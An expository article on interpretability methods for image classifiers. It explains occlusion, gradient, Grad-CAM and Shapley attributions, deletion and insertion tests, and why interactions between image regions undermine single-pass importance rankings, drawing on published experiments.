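# Feature interdependence in image classifiers and why single-pass importance rankings miss it

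## What does it mean to say that a region of an image is important?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one number for every class on a fixed list, such as "sheep", "cow" or "tennis ball". Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Much of the research uses networks trained on ImageNet, whose 2012 training set holds 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Such a network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The output doesn't show which parts of the picture the prediction was based on.

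Knowing which regions of an image are important to a classifier can help people find its faults. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, ran ResNet50, a widely used network, on a photograph of several sheep and found that it also detected a cow. Their map showed that the pixels most important to the cow detection were on the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training data held too few black sheep. A classifier can also give the right answer by relying on the wrong part of the image. If it has learned to detect cows by the grass around them, testing it on cows on grass will not expose the fault, but a map that highlights the grass might. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used their maps to find bias in datasets. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies both RISE and Grad-CAM to classifiers for industrial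 inspection.

A region of an image is important here if it matters to the classifier, and it may not be the region a person would point to. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. The blank area on its left, which an outline of the digit would miss, is strong evidence for the class because a stroke there would turn the 3 into an 8.

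### Removing a region

The most direct test of a region's importance is to cover it and see how the classifier's output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the output at each position, to find out whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to the lettering on the car, but covering the wheel affected the prediction most.

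To define importance, we first divide the image into regions. A region is any set of pixels that the experimenter shows or removes as a unit, such as a square patch, a superpixel (a cluster of neighbouring pixels of similar colour) or a segment that follows the outline of an object. The target score is the classifier's output for the class being explained, as a logit or a probability.

An ordinary classifier needs a value for every pixel, so an experimenter removes a region by replacing its pixels with a stand-in. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features from a model. For images, the stand-ins include zeros, flat grey, a blurred copy of the original and a fill from a generative model. Each can disturb the result in its own way, as a later section explains.

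Write v(S) for the target score when only the regions in the set S are visible. If N is the set of all regions, v(N) is the score of the untouched image and v(∅) the score when every region is gone. The drop for region i is the fall in the target score when region i goes and everything else stays as it is:

drop of i = v(S) − v(S without i)

The other regions visible at the time are the context of the measurement. Most often, S is the whole image and the context is everything except i, but the definition applies equally when part of the image is already covered. An image with d regions has 2^d possible sets S, so a 7 by 7 grid of patches has about 563 trillion.

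The choice between logit and probability affects how large a drop looks. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the rival class has a logit of 0. A removal that lowers the target logit from 4 to 3 lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.95, while one that lowers the logit from 1 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.50. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit when generating images to maximise a class score, because a probability can rise merely because the other classes' logits fall. Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability. Both choices remain in use, so drops from two studies are not always comparable.

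### Scoring the regions

Occlusion formalizes the grey-square test. It scores each region by how much the output drops when that region alone is removed from the full image, v(N) − v(N without i). This takes one run of the classifier per region and one more for the untouched image, so it needs little computation when there are few regions. A window that slides in small steps requires many more runs. For example, a 64-pixel-wide square window that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The advantage of occlusion is that every score is a measured change in the classifier's output. Its limitation, as Covert and colleagues point out, is that it considers only the context in which every other region is visible. It therefore leaves out any interaction between regions, the amount by which one region's effect depends on whether another is present.

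Gradient methods measure importance without removing any part of the image. They use the gradient of the target score at each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes by a very small amount. Simonyan and colleagues aimed to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score. They started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. All of them can be computed in a single backward pass. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among a pixel's colour channels. Samek and colleagues object that a gradient indicates which change would make the picture more or less of a car, rather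 than what makes it a car now. Tiny changes to the wheel's pixels can also leave the score unchanged even when covering the whole wheel would change it a great deal.

Grad-CAM takes its gradients deeper in the network, at the last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid (14 by 14 in the VGG network) that records how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every cell of every map and average it over each grid, which gives each map one weight. They then sum the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero, which leaves only the places that favour the class. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the result looked much like an occlusion map but took orders of magnitude less computation. Grad-CAM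 still measures local sensitivity at the full image.

Shapley values deal with the single context of occlusion by averaging over all of them. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players, and Lundberg and Lee made it a common measure of feature importance for single predictions with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The players are now regions and the payoff is the target score. The value of region i is

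φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The second bracket is the effect of region i in context S. The first is a weight, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the usual reading of it: if the regions arrive one by one in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three regions, the empty context and the full one each get a weight of 1/3, and the two contexts with a single other region get 1/6 each. The values of all the regions add up to v(N) − v(∅), so they share out the whole score with nothing left over. The price is 2^d evaluations, which is generally out of reach beyond about 20 regions, and in practice people estimate the average from a sample of orders. RISE, the method of Petsiuk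 and colleagues, is a close relative. It covers the image with thousands of random masks (8,000 for ResNet50) and scores each pixel by the average target score over the masks that leave it visible.

### From a heatmap to a ranking

A heatmap shows such scores as a coloured overlay on the image. Sorting the locations from highest score to lowest turns it into a ranking. If the scores are for pixels and the regions are larger, ranking the regions requires first summing or averaging the scores within each one. Sorting discards the differences between scores, so the top region ranks first whether its score is far above the next or only slightly above it.

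A definition of importance must also specify how to treat negative scores. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents an attribution method for the VMamba image model, ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so a pixel that counts heavily against the class ranks near the top. Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, which puts such regions at the bottom.

A single-pass ranking lists an image's regions in order of importance before any region is removed, and the list doesn't change afterward. Gradient and Shapley rankings are both single-pass in this sense, although a gradient ranking takes one backward pass and a Shapley ranking may take many thousands of runs, most of them on partly covered images.

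Different methods often produce different rankings for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Choosing among the methods requires a test, and agreement with human judgement is not a suitable one when the classifier may rely on things a human would ignore.

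### Deletion and insertion curves

The usual test of a ranking is to remove regions in ranked order and measure how the classifier's score changes. Most later work follows the version by Petsiuk and colleagues. They run the classifier on the full image, set the top-ranked batch of pixels to zero, run it again, and continue until the image is blank. The deletion curve plots the target score against the fraction of pixels removed. If the prediction depends on the top-ranked pixels, the curve falls steeply and the area under it is small. Since the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, this area equals the average height of the curve.

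The insertion curve tracks how the score rises as pixels are restored to an image with its content removed, starting with the most important, so a large area under this curve is good. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues began with a heavily blurred copy of the image, because a classifier may mistake an oval patch of picture on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

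On ImageNet photographs and ResNet50, RISE had an average deletion area of 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding occlusion window. Its insertion area was 0.727, against 0.677 and 0.662 respectively. The gaps in deletion are small, and the same paper introduced both RISE and the test, so these figures are more useful for showing the scale of the scores than for ranking the methods. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) also applies both curves to systems that draw boxes around objects.

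In an earlier version, Samek and colleagues replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values and stopped after 100 patches, about 16 per cent of the image. They measured the area over the curve, which is the average fall from the starting score, so a larger value means a better ranking. They also compared each ranking with a random order, and gradient rankings did worse than random on one of their three collections of photographs.

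Both of these deletion tests remove the most important region first. A test can also start with the least important region, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the usual names for the two orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF). If the ranking is good, the score should drop early under MoRF and stay high for a long time under LeRF. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) describes these as the two most common strategies for testing attribution methods, and *MambaLIFT* reports the areas for both on 1,000 images.

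Removing the most relevant regions first tests how well the classifier performs without the top-ranked regions, while removing the least relevant first tests how well it performs with only those regions. A ranking can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Removing the least relevant first shows the same sets of regions as the insertion curve in reverse, so the two curves would be mirror images if both used the same replacement for hidden regions. If regions are removed one at a time, either order tests only d + 1 of the 2^d possible sets of regions, and the ranking determines which.

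Samek and colleagues define the procedure recursively: the image at step k is the image at step k − 1 with the k-th location on the list wiped out. The list stays fixed while the image changes. By the time the tenth region is removed, the first nine are gone, but its occlusion score was measured with them visible and its gradient was computed on the original image. A Shapley value takes other contexts into account, but it combines them into one number that stays the same at every step. This wouldn't matter if each region added a fixed amount to the target score regardless of what else was visible, because the drops measured at the start would then remain accurate. Using a single-pass ranking as a removal order assumes something close to this, namely that an order fixed on the full image stays right as the image changes.

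## How can removing one region change the importance of another?

Removing one region can change the importance of another when a classifier does not simply add up the evidence from each. Suppose a network can recognise a bird from either its head or its wing. While the head is visible, covering the wing lowers the score only a little. Once the head is covered, the prediction depends mostly on the wing, so covering the wing as well lowers the score a great deal, even though the wing's pixels are the same in both cases.

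### The interaction between two regions

Take two regions, i and j, and a context S that contains neither of them. The effect of j is the rise in the target score when j appears, which equals the drop when it disappears again. With i hidden, the effect of j is v(S + j) − v(S), where S + j means S with j added. With i visible, it is v(S + i + j) − v(S + i). The interaction of i and j in context S is the effect with i visible minus the effect with i hidden:

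interaction = [v(S + i + j) − v(S + i)] − [v(S + j) − v(S)]

= v(S + i + j) − v(S + i) − v(S + j) + v(S)

The interaction is therefore the change in j's effect when i is present rather than absent. Swapping i and j doesn't change the second line, so the interaction is also the change in i's effect when j is present rather than absent.

The formula comes from game theory, where it is called the discrete derivative. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) derives it by comparing what two players earn together with what they earn separately. The interaction is positive if they earn more together and negative if they earn less. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes zero interaction as the case where adding j has the same influence whether or not i is already there.

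Two regions are redundant (a negative interaction) if each matters less while the other is visible, and synergistic (a positive interaction) if each matters more.

### Three invented examples

The tables below describe a photograph of a bird on a branch, divided into the head (H), the wing (W) and the branch (B). The scores are invented logits for the bird's class. In each example the branch adds a fixed amount whatever else is visible, so only the head and the wing interact.

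| Visible regions | Partial overlap | Exact duplicate | Only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| W | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| H and W | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| H and B | 7.5 | 10 | 2 |
| W and B | 6.5 | 10 | 2 |
| H, W and B | 8.5 | 10 | 10 |

Subtracting one row from another gives the drops, and the formula gives the interactions.

| | Partial overlap | Exact duplicate | Only together |
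|---|---|---|---|
| Drop of H on the full image | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Drop of W on the full image | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Drop of B on the full image | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Drop of W once H is gone | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Drop of H once W is gone | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Interaction of H and W | −4 | −8 | +8 |

In the partial overlap, the separate scores of the head and the wing add up to 11, but together they score only 7, so their interaction is −4. On the full image, the head ranks first, the branch second and the wing third. Removing the head raises the wing's drop from 1 to 5 while the branch's drop stays at 1.5, so the wing moves from last place to first.

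In the exact-duplicate case, removing either the head or the wing from the full image causes no drop, because the other keeps the score at 10. Removing the branch causes a drop of 2, so the branch looks like the only region that matters. But removing both the head and the wing lowers the score from 10 to 2.

In the third example, by contrast, the head and the wing each have a drop of 8, and with the branch the three drops add up to 18 on an image that scores only 10. The total counts the same 8 points twice, because removing either the head or the wing loses all 8. Once the head is removed, removing the wing doesn't lower the score any further.

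The interaction also links single drops to joint ones. If S is everything except i and j, then

drop of i and j together = drop of i + drop of j − interaction

For the partial overlap this gives 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, and for the third example 8 + 8 − 8 = 8. Adding one fixed score per region cannot reproduce all the single and joint drops. In the partial overlap, the head must score 2 and the wing 1 to match the single drops, but these scores add up to 3, and the joint drop is 7.

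Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a general test called Sensitivity-n. A scoring method passes for a given n if the scores of every set of n features add up to the change in output when those features are removed together. They proved that occlusion and four gradient-based methods pass for every n only when the model behaves linearly. One number per feature is not enough to represent the interactions between features as well.

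### Saturation and alternative evidence

Redundancy arises when a network has more evidence than it can use. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe a toy network whose output grows with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat, which is called saturation. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and leaves the output unchanged. As with an exact duplicate, removing the second input lowers the output only once the first is gone.

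A curve that levels off gradually gives a partial overlap instead. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. If two regions each supply half of x, either one alone gives 0.918. Removing one while the other is visible therefore lowers the output by only 0.075, and the interaction is −0.84. The gradient and these drops are both small because the curve flattens as x approaches 1.

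Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in Inception, a 22-layer network trained on ImageNet. They took thirty random photographs and raised the brightness of all the pixels together from zero to full. The probability of the top class levelled off for every photograph, usually at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activity in the intermediate layers levelled off too, so the softmax function can't be the whole cause. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that gradients flatten once the network has learned a feature well and the image lies far from the boundary between classes. The experiment is only indirect evidence of redundancy between regions, because a dimmed photograph still contains every part of the object.

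Networks can also use alternative evidence for a class. One group of units may respond to a head and another to a wing, while a later unit passes on whichever signal is stronger, so either part is enough to identify the class.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, created two redundant regions for a network trained on ImageNet. They started with an image of random noise, kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels of two patches until either patch alone gave the same output as both. Removing one patch then doesn't change the output, so a test based on single removals gives both a score of zero. They argue that the two patches should get equal credit. They also tried Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, and it tended to credit only one patch. The experiment shows that two regions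 can be fully redundant to a network trained in the ordinary way, but not how often this happens in photographs, since the patches were made for the purpose.

Redundancy can also be spread over many small regions. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes, the resulting maps centred on the main subject only when the squares were large. A small square leaves most of the object visible, which may be enough for the prediction. They suggest something similar happens with the pixels in the middle of a handwritten zero, where deleting one pixel has little effect but deleting several together lowers the score.

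### Conjunctions of parts

Synergy arises when a network's response depends on several inputs being present together. Consider a unit that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative. If each input is 1, either alone gives 1 − 1 = 0, while both together give 2 − 1 = 1. This is a smaller version of the third example. The unit has a threshold, whereas Shrikumar and colleagues' toy network has a ceiling, but both depend only on the sum of the inputs. Two regions that feed the same sum can therefore be synergistic where the response is starting to rise and redundant where it is levelling off.

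Taking the smaller of two inputs has the same effect, because the output is zero unless both are on. Shrikumar and colleagues used this case to show a weakness in a simple version of DeepLIFT, their method, which compares a network's activity on a given input with its activity on a neutral one. The simple version assigned all the importance to the smaller input, although the output depended on both.

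Dhamdhere and colleagues generalize such cases with "interaction functions", which equal a constant when every member of a chosen set is present and zero otherwise. In the third example, the head and the wing form such a set, and the constant is 8. The researchers expect deep networks to contain many strong interactions because the layers build filters and other complex features out of pixels.

To detect a conjunction of distant parts, a network must combine information about them. A vision transformer divides the image into a grid of patches and combines information through self-attention, in which each patch's representation takes in information from others. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports experiments that limited attention in one such model, DINOv2, to either nearby or distant patches. The model's ability to recognise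 objects by the arrangement of their parts depended on attention between patches more than two steps apart on a 16 by 16 grid. A transformer that was worse at this task depended less on such long-range attention. Because the experiments restricted attention and left the image intact, they identify a route by which distant regions can interact but don't measure the sign or size of any interaction in the target score.

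Sundararajan and colleagues write that removing a feature may cause a small or a large change depending on whether it interacts "disjunctively or conjunctively" with the rest. Two parts interact disjunctively if either one is enough, and conjunctively if the network needs both.

### Logits, probabilities and rival classes

Regions can also interact because of the choice of target score. Suppose there are two classes, and the rival class always has a logit of 4. The target logit is 0 on a blank image. Regions i and j each add 2 to it, and a third region, k, adds 4. Because these contributions are additive, the regions don't interact when the score is the target logit, but they do when it is the target probability.

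| Visible from i and j | Target logit without k | Probability without k | Target logit with k | Probability with k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.018 | 4 | 0.500 |
| one of them | 2 | 0.119 | 6 | 0.881 |
| both | 4 | 0.500 | 8 | 0.982 |

Without k, the interaction of i and j is 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = +0.28. With k visible, it is 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 = −0.28. The softmax curve is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same two regions are synergistic when the class is unlikely and redundant when it is already fairly likely.

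The example also shows how summarising an interaction in one number can mislead. A pair of regions in an image with d regions has 2^(d − 2) possible contexts, and the interaction can differ in each. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes two standard summaries, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, as weighted averages over these contexts. With three regions, both indices give equal weight to the context with k and the context without it, so both are zero in this example, even though the interaction in each context is quite large on a scale from 0 to 1. The three bird examples don't have this problem, because the branch is additive and the interaction is the same whether or not the branch is visible.

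*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) measures synergy between regions, using the probability of a correct classification as the score. Its method for picking key regions gives up some total importance to get a set with less synergy. Some of the measured synergy may come from the softmax curve rather than from how the network combines the regions.

A class's probability also depends on evidence for rival classes, such as the ball in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a Pomeranian. Suppose the dog's face adds 4 to the dog logit, the ball adds 2 to the tennis ball logit, and both logits start at 0. The face adds 4 to the dog logit with or without the ball, but it raises the dog's probability from 0.50 to 0.98 when the ball is hidden and from 0.12 to 0.88 when the ball is visible. The ball increases the face's effect on the probability from 0.48 to 0.76, an interaction of +0.28.

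The ball lowers the dog's probability by 0.38 when the face is hidden, but by only 0.10 when the face is visible. The ball therefore matters less when the face is visible, even though the interaction is positive. The terms redundancy and synergy fit best when both regions support the class.

Evidence against a class can also affect that class's output. Ancona and colleagues found pixels in handwritten digits whose removal raised the target output, so the drop in output was negative. But such evidence need not interact with anything. Khakzar and colleagues optimised a patch to activate one class without changing the output for another, whether or not a second patch supporting that other class was present.

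### Interaction in the classifier and correlation in the data

Whether two features interact depends on how the classifier's score responds to them, which can't be inferred from whether they tend to appear together in photographs. Heads and wings nearly always appear together in pictures of birds, but a classifier could add 6 for a head and 5 for a wing, with no interaction. Interacting features also need not be correlated, since a classifier could require two patterns that appear together only by chance.

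The two are easy to confuse because some ways of removing a region make v(S) depend on the correlation. *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to remove features. One sets them to zero, and the other averages the model's output over the values they tend to take, given the features that remain.

Suppose a classifier adds 6 for a head and 5 for a wing, and half of all pictures contain both parts while half contain neither. Setting missing regions to zero gives scores of 0 with neither part visible, 6 with only the head, 5 with only the wing and 11 with both, so the interaction is 11 − 6 − 5 + 0 = 0. Averaging instead over pictures that match the visible regions gives 11 when either or both parts are visible, because each part implies the other, and 5.5 when neither is visible. The interaction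 is now 11 − 11 − 11 + 5.5 = −5.5, although the classifier is the same and purely additive.

Both numbers are correct, but the zero measures only how the classifier uses the two regions, while the −5.5 also reflects how well one region predicts the other. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites a related objection by Kumar and colleagues, who argue that Shapley-based importance has limits in both its mathematics and its meaning, especially when features depend on one another.

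### Redundancy in one direction

The interaction formula is symmetric, but some definitions of redundancy have a direction. Masoomi and colleagues measure the importance of i using only the contexts that contain j. If the result is zero, i is directionally redundant with respect to j. If j is also directionally redundant with respect to i, the two are mutually redundant.

Their main example is a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It classified the sentence "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. "Surprisingly" had no influence when "worst" was present, but "worst" still had some influence when "surprisingly" was present. "Worst" and "awful" each made the other redundant.

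A symmetric interaction can remove all of one region's effect but only part of the other's. Suppose the score is 0 with both regions hidden, 3 with only region i visible, 8 with only region j visible and 8 with both visible. The interaction is 8 − 3 − 8 + 0 = −3, so each region adds 3 points less when the other is visible. Region i then adds nothing, while j still adds 5 points. Masoomi and colleagues object that symmetric measures miss this difference. The interaction alone does miss it, but anyone who also knows the two regions' separate effects can work out the direction.

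In the exact-duplicate bird example, the head and the wing are mutually redundant. In the partial-overlap example, they are not redundant in this strict sense, because each still has some effect while the other is visible. A visible head reduces the wing's effect by four fifths, and a visible wing reduces the head's effect by two thirds.

Masoomi and colleagues also tested their definition on images. In handwritten digits, they masked the features it identified as directionally redundant, about 78 per cent of the total, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. When they masked the other 22 per cent instead, accuracy fell to 13 per cent, close to chance for ten digits. The definition gives a score of zero both to features that another feature replaces and to features that never mattered. Images with uniform backgrounds had the most redundancy, so part of the 78 per cent may be blank background.

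## How much do regions depend on one another in real classifiers?

Measuring every interaction in a photograph is impractical. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of patches, and for each pair there are about 141 trillion ways to show or hide the other patches. Researchers have instead compared a few drops in score that would be equal if regions didn't interact, searched for separate parts of an image that are each enough for the prediction, or followed one region's influence through the layers of a network. Most of this work used convolutional networks. There is less evidence on vision transformers, and it is less direct.

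### Masking patches one at a time and all together

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports an early test using BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50. BagNet computes its evidence for each class from small square windows of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and averages that evidence over all the windows. Two regions too far apart to share a window cannot interact in BagNet's logits. With 33-pixel windows, the correct class was among the top five predictions for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs, so classifying these photographs fairly well doesn't require interaction between distant regions.

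Brendel and Bethge then checked whether ordinary networks behave in the same way. They divided each image into square patches and selected every second patch in every second row. The selected patches cover about a quarter of the image, with gaps between them as wide as the patches themselves. They replaced these patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. If the patches don't interact,

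drop of all the selected patches together = sum of their separate drops

BagNet satisfies this equation whenever the gaps are wider than its windows. For the other networks, Brendel and Bethge computed the correlation between the two sides and repeated the test with different patch sizes. They used logits, so the softmax function cannot have caused any interaction they found.

Brendel and Bethge compared VGG-16, a 16-layer network, with ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. VGG-16 showed few interactions between image parts more than 30 pixels apart, about 13 per cent of the width of a standard 224-pixel image. These interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks.

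A high correlation between the joint drop and the sum of the separate drops is weaker evidence of additivity than finding that the two are equal. In the partial-overlap bird, the separate drops for the head and the wing add up to 3, but their joint drop is 7. If the joint drop were 7/3 of the sum in every photograph, the correlation would be 1 despite the redundancy. The test is good at detecting interactions that vary between images, but it can miss one that keeps this ratio constant.

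In a second experiment, Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 most important 8-by-8-pixel patches, about 13 per cent of the image. When they chose the patches with the heatmap of the 17-pixel BagNet, the average probability of the leading class after masking was 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50, 0.33 for DenseNet-169 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. They take this as a sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships. Redundancy would have the same effect, because the rest of the object could make up for the masked patches.

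VGG-16's weak long-range interaction is a poor guide to later models. These results predate vision transformers, and even in 2019 VGG-16 was the network most similar to BagNet.

### Several sufficient sets in one image

A sufficient set is a set of regions that keeps the target score above a chosen threshold when all other regions are hidden. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) used a VGG network to search for such sets in all 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and hid patches by setting their pixels to zero. A set qualified if the predicted class kept at least 90 per cent of its original probability, and if hiding any one of the set's patches as well lowered the probability below that level.

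Testing all 2^49 sets is impractical, so the researchers used a beam search, which extends several candidate sets in parallel. A heatmap first ranks the patches, and the search starts with the w highest-ranked patches, each as its own set. At every step, it extends each set with each of the 15 highest-ranked patches not already in it, runs the classifier on the resulting 15w candidates and keeps the w with the highest probability. It continues until the sets reach the threshold. With w = 15, each step takes 225 runs. Finding the sets for one photograph took 28 seconds on average, compared with 3 seconds for a Grad-CAM map.

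The search found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, a fifth of the image, in about 80 per cent of the photographs. When Shitole and colleagues picked patches in the order given by Grad-CAM or I-GOS, a method that optimises a mask, ten patches were enough in only about 50 per cent of photographs. They then counted how many clearly different sufficient sets the widest search found in each photograph.

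| Sufficient sets found | Images, if sets share no patch | Images, if sets may share one patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

Shitole and colleagues report averages of 1.87 sets per image without overlap and 4.51 with an overlap of one patch, which they summarise as about two and about five. The percentages don't fit those averages. Without overlap, they imply an average of about 1.2, and the remaining 3 per cent of images would each need more than twenty separate sets to raise it to 1.87. A more cautious summary is that the search found two or more non-overlapping sets in just under a fifth of the photographs. The true share may be higher, since a narrower search with w = 3 found them in only 13 per cent, and the wider search may have missed some too.

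Two sufficient sets with no patch in common are strongly redundant. If the class has a probability close to 1 on the full image and close to 0 on a blank one, each set alone gives at least 0.9. Both together give at most 1, so their interaction is at most 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.8. Some of this redundancy may arise because the softmax curve flattens near 1. The interaction among patches inside one set is harder to interpret. Each patch is needed to stay above the threshold, but removing it may lower the probability only from 0.91 to 0.89, which wouldn't indicate much synergy.

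Some photographs do show a clear dependence between parts. VGG classified a picture of a seashore as a shopping cart because of a fence. The probability of "shopping cart" was above 83 per cent with the fence and its reflection visible, and 52 per cent with the fence alone. The reflection alone wasn't enough for the prediction, but it added about 31 percentage points when the fence was visible.

Shitole and colleagues designed the structured attention graph to present such information. It starts from up to three sufficient sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows the smaller sets left after removing one patch, then another, with the classifier's confidence for each. Readers can therefore see how much confidence drops when the same patch is removed from several different sets.

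Sixty engineering students took part in a test of the graphs, divided at random among the graphs, I-GOS maps and Grad-CAM maps. For each of ten photographs, the students saw two partly covered versions and chose the one that the classifier would assign to the original class with more confidence. Those with graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten, against 5.4 with I-GOS, 5.3 with Grad-CAM and an expected 5 from guessing. The graph users could also click on an answer to highlight the relevant parts of the graph. This helped them, as a further group who had graphs without the highlighting scored lower, though still significantly higher than the heatmap groups. The questions favoured the graphs, which contain confidences for partly covered images, but the results also show that these students learned little about combinations of regions from a single heatmap.

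Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), from the same university, later extended this kind of counting to transformers in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They found that transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, tend to use several parts of an image jointly. Traditional convolutional networks, and transformers trained by distillation (learning from another network's outputs), more often reach a confident prediction from any of several smaller sets of parts. The first pattern resembles synergy and the second redundancy, so a newer architecture may change the sign of the interactions as well as their strength.

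Jiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to normalization, the step that rescales a network's internal activity. Batch normalization, which uses statistics from many training images, made models less likely to combine parts, while group and layer normalization, which use one image at a time, made them more likely to. If this explanation is right, two networks with similar layers can differ in how much they depend on combinations of regions.

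### Finding interacting groups through second derivatives

A search over patches can only find groups whose shapes fit the grid. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for interactions between single pixels, using the Hessian of a class's logit, which is the table of its second derivatives. The entry for pixels i and j is the rate at which the gradient at i changes as j changes. This is the same comparison as in the interaction formula, but with tiny changes to the pixels instead of removals.

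The method starts from a segmented image. In each segment, it picks as a seed the pixel with the highest score under Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. It then computes the second derivatives between the seed and every other pixel and adds the pixels whose value is above a threshold to the seed's group, up to 2,000 for ImageNet. If the group is still too small, the pixel that interacts most strongly with the seed becomes a new seed. The process stops after five groups, and a second procedure scores each group by how strongly the output responds to joint changes in its pixels.

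Second derivatives are awkward to use on many ordinary networks because their activation function, ReLU, consists of two straight lines and has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere. Mehrotra and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve, so the second derivatives describe a slightly altered network. They also warn that second derivatives shrink where the output has levelled off, so they use second derivatives only to find groups, not to score them. The rule as written keeps only positive values above the threshold, so a strongly negative second derivative doesn't put a pair in a group.

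The researchers tested the H-Sets groups on VGG16, ResNet101, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV3, with 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet and from CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with values estimated from their neighbours and measures the area over the falling accuracy curve; a larger area is better. On ImageNet, H-Sets scored between 0.26 and 0.38, depending on the network, which was 0.02 to 0.04 above the next-best method. On CUB it scored between 0.60 and 0.65, a lead of 0.01 to 0.05. The next-best method on CUB was usually Integrated Gradients, which ignores interactions.

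It's hard to tell how much of this lead comes from the interactions. Raising the threshold for second derivatives from 0.1 to 0.8 left the score on MobileNet between 0.37 and 0.41 with no clear trend. Replacing the Integrated Gradients seeds with random ones lowered the scores on the bird photographs from 0.60–0.65 to 0.49–0.57, below plain Integrated Gradients for three of the four networks. On ImageNet, the version with random seeds still scored far above Integrated Gradients for VGG16 and MobileNet, so the grouping seems to help there.

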